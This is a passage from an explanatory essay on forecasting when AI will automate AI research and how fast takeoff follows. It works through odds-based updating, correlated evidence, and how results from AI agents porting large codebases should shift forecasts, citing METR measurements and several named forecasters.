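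Others changed their minds after the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes new forecasts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who changed their timeline between January and April 2026 shortened it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked independently, because they relied on much of the same evidence and on one another. Kokotajlo, for example, set his doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

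### The case for moving less

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, moved his forecast by only about a year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) accepts that agents have become much better at coding but doubts that this shows AI companies can soon replace their staff. As AI takes over coding, the staff spend less of their time on it, and some of their remaining work could take AI many more years to master.

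He also thinks time horizons overstate AI's abilities. METR times people who are new to the code, while someone who works on it every day might in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time. For those tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to little more than an hour of an employee's work. He also cites a METR rule of thumb that an AI given tasks at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so a company with such tasks cannot dismiss its engineers.

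Wiblin's best argument against expecting too much from easier engineering comes from history. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared software. Yet Wiblin thought better tools had only kept AI progress roughly constant, because the remaining problems kept getting harder. Computing power could also limit a company whose staff were all AI.

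METR's November report weakens this last point. As Mowshowitz summarises it, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the report doesn't answer Wiblin's question of whether training on easily checked work improves AI at other work. His examples of other work include a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by AI agents. In July, the two businesses were serving customers but losing money.

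The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a large panel of forecasters surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

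The panel forecast a much broader milestone than automated AI R&D. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could automate AI research and still fall short of this standard in law or management. Someone could therefore accept both Clark's 2028 forecast and the panel's 2050 forecast without contradiction, but only if they expected automated AI research to take a long time to produce AI that can do everything else.

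The panel has also underestimated progress in coding. Its median expert and median superforecaster expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after that survey closed, although one reader pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

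These errors are a good reason to discount the panel's caution about programming, but a weaker reason to discount its date for AGI, which depends mostly on work that is much harder to check.

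## How far should porting results move a takeoff forecast?

After seeing what agents could do with very large software tasks, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that companies would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028, while Cotra left hers for 2026 unchanged. How far a forecast should move depends on how much more likely the result is if automation is near than if it is far.

### Updating by odds

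Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. The rule for updating on new evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if automation is near) / P(evidence if automation is far)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a ratio of 2 raises a 15% forecast to 26%, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Here, "near" means that AI companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028, and "far" means they don't.

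The change in Greenblatt's odds shows how strong he thought the evidence was. His probability of full automation rose from 15% to perhaps 26%, which raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.35, a factor of about 2.0. His revision from 15% to 30% would raise the odds to 0.43, a factor of about 2.4, but a footnote in his Redwood Research essay explains that the 30% is for parity, a weaker milestone than full automation. The factor of 2.0 is itself imprecise, since he calls his guesses unstable. If his earlier probability was really 13% or 17%, the factor would be 2.4 or 1.7.

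This factor covers all of Greenblatt's reasons, including his expectation that companies would train with much more computing power, so ports can account for only part of it. Factors from separate pieces of evidence multiply, so if ports and similar software projects accounted for half of the move, their factor was √2, or about 1.4. That alone would have raised his forecast from 15% to 20%. If they accounted for a quarter, it would have risen only to 17%.

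### Results that were likely anyway

A result that is about equally likely in both cases has a factor near 1. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and observations that would distinguish them. On both paths, AI gets very good at self-contained coding problems with clear answers. On the slow path, it gets little further and particularly struggles with problems that take people more than a few hours.

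A full test suite shows whether a port works, so a successful port fits both paths. The size of the Bun port fits the slow path less well, although much of that size came from many small tasks.

Suppose a forecaster gives an agent a 95% chance of completing a port if automation is near and 90% if it is far. Success then multiplies the odds that automation is near by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises a forecast of 26% to 27%. Failure multiplies the odds by 5/10, or 0.5, which lowers the forecast from 26% to 15%. Failures therefore deserve more attention than successes on ports that agents should find easy.

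Companies have little reason to publicise their failures. Suppose agents succeed at 30% of hard ports if automation is near and 10% if it is far. If a forecaster picks one port in advance and it succeeds, the odds that automation is near triple. But if companies attempt 20 such ports and announce only those that work, the chance of at least one announcement is 99.9% if automation is near and 88% if it is far. Hearing about a success then multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Benchmarks such as XStack avoid this problem because they report every attempt.

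### Counting the same ability twice

Multiplying factors works only when each piece of evidence adds information the others don't. Results on coding benchmarks and ports often improve together because a generally stronger model does better at both.

Suppose the chance that a strong new model exists by some date is 60% if automation is near and 30% if it is far off. A strong model passes any given coding test 90% of the time, and a weaker one 20%. The table compares the correct factor with the one a forecaster would get by treating each test as independent evidence.

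| Tests passed | Correct factor | Factor if counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

After five passes, the forecaster is almost certain that the model is strong. But a strong model is only twice as likely if automation is near as if it is not, so any number of passes can at most double the odds that automation is near. If the first four tests are benchmarks and the fifth is a port, passing the port adds almost no evidence.

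The August forecast from the AI Futures Project shows how easily this can happen. The group used three methods to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo described them as independent and became slightly more confident.

The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests. All three methods used the same underlying model of AI progress, and the same people guessed the parameters. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The three measures also rise together when models get better at coding. A model that can do large ports is likely to have a longer time horizon, speed up engineers more and bring in more money, so a forecaster who has already counted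 these shouldn't count its ports as a fourth reason.

A porting result warrants a separate factor in the forecast when it differs from what the model's other scores would predict. If two models had the same general ability but only one could port a training system unaided, that difference would be new information.

### Sooner does not mean faster

Porting results could inform forecasts of when AI automates research engineering, when it automates all AI R&D, and how fast takeoff then goes. They bear most directly on research engineering, but even there they provide little evidence about work that is expensive to check, such as tuning a full-scale training run.

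Automating all AI R&D also requires research taste, which ports can't measure, so forecasters need other evidence for it. In August, Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, because of an evaluation of it by P-Zero Research. A company also needs computing power to run the experiments its AI researchers choose, however well they write the code.

Takeoff speed depends on what happens after that. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest takeoffs usually occur when each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Let b be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes time d, then n doublings take

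d + db + db² + … + dbⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

If each doubling takes b times as long as the one before, five doublings together take 2.8 times as long as the first alone when b is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* scenario, and 7.4 times as long when b is 1.2. The later model's median b is 1.2 when only research taste improves, though b is below 1 in 38% of its simulations. More computing power and better coding would make takeoff faster than these figures imply.

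The value of b comes from estimates of three quantities that ports don't measure: how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a typical one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

A port can still affect a takeoff forecast indirectly, because the model links early automation with fast takeoff. In its simulations, b is 0.7 or lower in 17% of all runs and in 35% of those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. If one run in ten reaches superhuman coding that early, and a port persuades a forecaster to raise this to 15%, the share with b at 0.7 or lower rises only from 17% to 18%. Kokotajlo also doubts the link, because companies will have far more computing power if automation comes late, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

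A forecaster also can't find the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. Greenblatt's median time from parity in AI R&D to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work is about 1.75 years, provided parity arrives before 2035, but the gap between his median dates for the two milestones is about 3.5 years. Each stage could take very long, and the later date includes possible delays from both.

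Even a forecast of fully automated AI research doesn't settle what happens afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often expect a delay after AI research is automated, for example because AI companies would struggle to collect data about other fields. Evidence of faster AI research shouldn't change their minds about that delay, and a code port gives them even less reason to reconsider it.

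### Putting a port into a takeoff model

Greenblatt's April essay for Redwood Research contains a model simple enough to work through by hand. Let L be how many times faster a company's staff work because of AI, and C how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Measured against progress without these changes,

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + ⅓

The first term represents better algorithms, which Greenblatt thinks account for about two thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

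A porting result would mainly change L. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI does port-like work three times as fast as people, then sees results that raise that estimate to ten times. If port-like work makes up 30% of the job, L rises from 1.25 to 1.37 under the bottleneck formula. With C unchanged, AI progress goes from 1.09 to 1.13 times its speed without AI. The table gives the speed of AI progress for other shares of port-like work.

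| Port-like share of the work | Port-like work 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 1.35 | 1.68 | 1.95 |

In April, Greenblatt's median forecast was that parity in AI R&D was five years away. If progress stayed at a constant speed, the revision from three times to ten times would bring parity forward by about two months with a 30% share, four months with 50%, and a year with 80%.

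The forecast also depends on the exponents. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the rest going to computing power. If port-like work has a 30% share and becomes ten times as fast, this range gives speeds from 1.07 to 1.16. That spread is much wider than the difference between speeding up port-like work tenfold and speeding it up without limit. A better estimate of how much a shortage of experiments slows research would therefore improve the forecast more than another successful port.

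A port could also raise C by making more chips usable. If it gave the company 16% more computing power for experiments, as in the earlier example of cheap ports, the speed would rise from 1.13 to 1.18.

This exercise covers only the direct effect of faster work. A port may also be evidence that AI is more capable than a forecaster had thought, and the odds factor accounts for that. Greenblatt warns against counting the resulting speed-up again, because his forecast already assumed that AI progress would accelerate as full automation approached.

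#### Comparing the model with measured acceleration

Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven speed of 1.7 from METR's November estimate for Anthropic. In Greenblatt's model with C at 1, that speed requires an L of about 3.7. Speeding up port-like work could produce that L by itself only if such work made up at least 73% of the job. Otherwise, AI must also be speeding up a lot of other work, or the estimate overstates AI's contribution.

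Cotra thinks the staff may have to work about ten times as fast for AI to double the speed of progress. She gives labour and computing power equal weight and assumes that ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. On these assumptions, code ports account for even less of the acceleration.

In a METR note, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. In Greenblatt's model, this makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

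Ports can distort this calculation, because a port may add a million lines without adding a feature. Kwa acknowledges the wider problem that AI may write longer code or code of little use. He estimates that researchers' output would have risen only about twofold if AI needed 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality. He thinks the true gain from coding agents is probably about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree.

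The measured acceleration is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers sped up. Counting that increase separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to less than half.

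METR's estimate deserves far more weight than a port because it measures the speed of AI progress itself. Before the report, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model put the chance of an AI-driven speed of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched this speed, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May. They recognise that such an unlikely result may also mean the model was wrong, which makes the new date less reliable than the calculation suggests.

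### Which ports should count most

The table grades possible results by the end of 2027. The chances are illustrative judgments, and forecasters who disagree can substitute their own. The factor for success is the ratio of the two chances of success, and the factor for failure is the ratio of the two chances of failure.

| Result | Chance if near | Chance if far | Factor if agents succeed | Factor if they keep failing |
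|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised port of public code with a full test suite | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Unsupervised port of private code with a full test suite | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Unsupervised ports of research code without tests, at least 95% correct | 85% | 60% | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| Unsupervised port of a private training system, accepted by its owners after small runs | 75% | 40% | 1.88 | 0.42 |
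| The same, accepted after a full-scale run at known cost, and repeated on several systems | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Another port like Bun's would raise a forecast of 26% only to 27%. Repeated failures would lower it to about 12%, because they would suggest that the agents' first success depended heavily on Sumner or on Bun's unusually good tests.

Using private code makes it less likely that a model has memorized the answer, and removing the supervisor shows whether agents can notice when they are solving the wrong problem. Success would raise the forecast to 29%, while continued failure would cut it to 8%, the largest fall in the table, because agents that still couldn't complete an ordinary port alone, even with a full set of tests, would hardly be close to replacing research engineers.

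Porting research code without tests is a better guide to whether agents can check their own work. Success on at least 95% of a varied set of such projects would raise the forecast to 33%. If the best agents stayed at around 75% while their other scores kept rising, the forecast should fall to about 12%, because their ability to check their work would be improving more slowly than their general ability.

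For a private training system, the owners' acceptance of the port matters because they know what the system must do and will suffer if it is wrong. If they accepted it after small runs, the forecast would rise to 40%, and the full result in the last row would raise it to 51%. A full-scale run can expose faults that appear only when many chips work together, as in the LoRA+ port. Knowing the cost shows whether agents are cheaper than engineers. Repeating the port on several systems makes it less likely that the first success depended on an easy system.

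Failure on that last test would lower the forecast only to 15%, because agents could be close to automating research and still fail such a strict test. The drop would also require an actual failure. A lack of announced ports is only weak evidence of one, because a company may port its training system without ever announcing it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures of automation, and a similar arrangement could cover ports that companies won't publish.

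A forecaster shouldn't multiply the table's factors together, because the results share a cause and an agent that passes the last test could probably pass the others. The new forecast also depends on the starting probability. Someone who already gives full automation by 2028 a 75% chance would move to 90% if agents passed the last test, but would drop to 43% if agents kept failing at well-tested private code.

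These factors apply to the date of full automation. For takeoff speed, the factor for success in any row is close to 1, apart from the weak link between early automation and fast takeoff. A forecaster could learn more from the reason for a failure. If agents write good ports but companies can't spare the chips to check them at full scale, the same shortage would slow automated researchers and make a slower takeoff more likely. If agents fail because of poor judgment, automation may come later, but takeoff could still be fast once their judgment improves.
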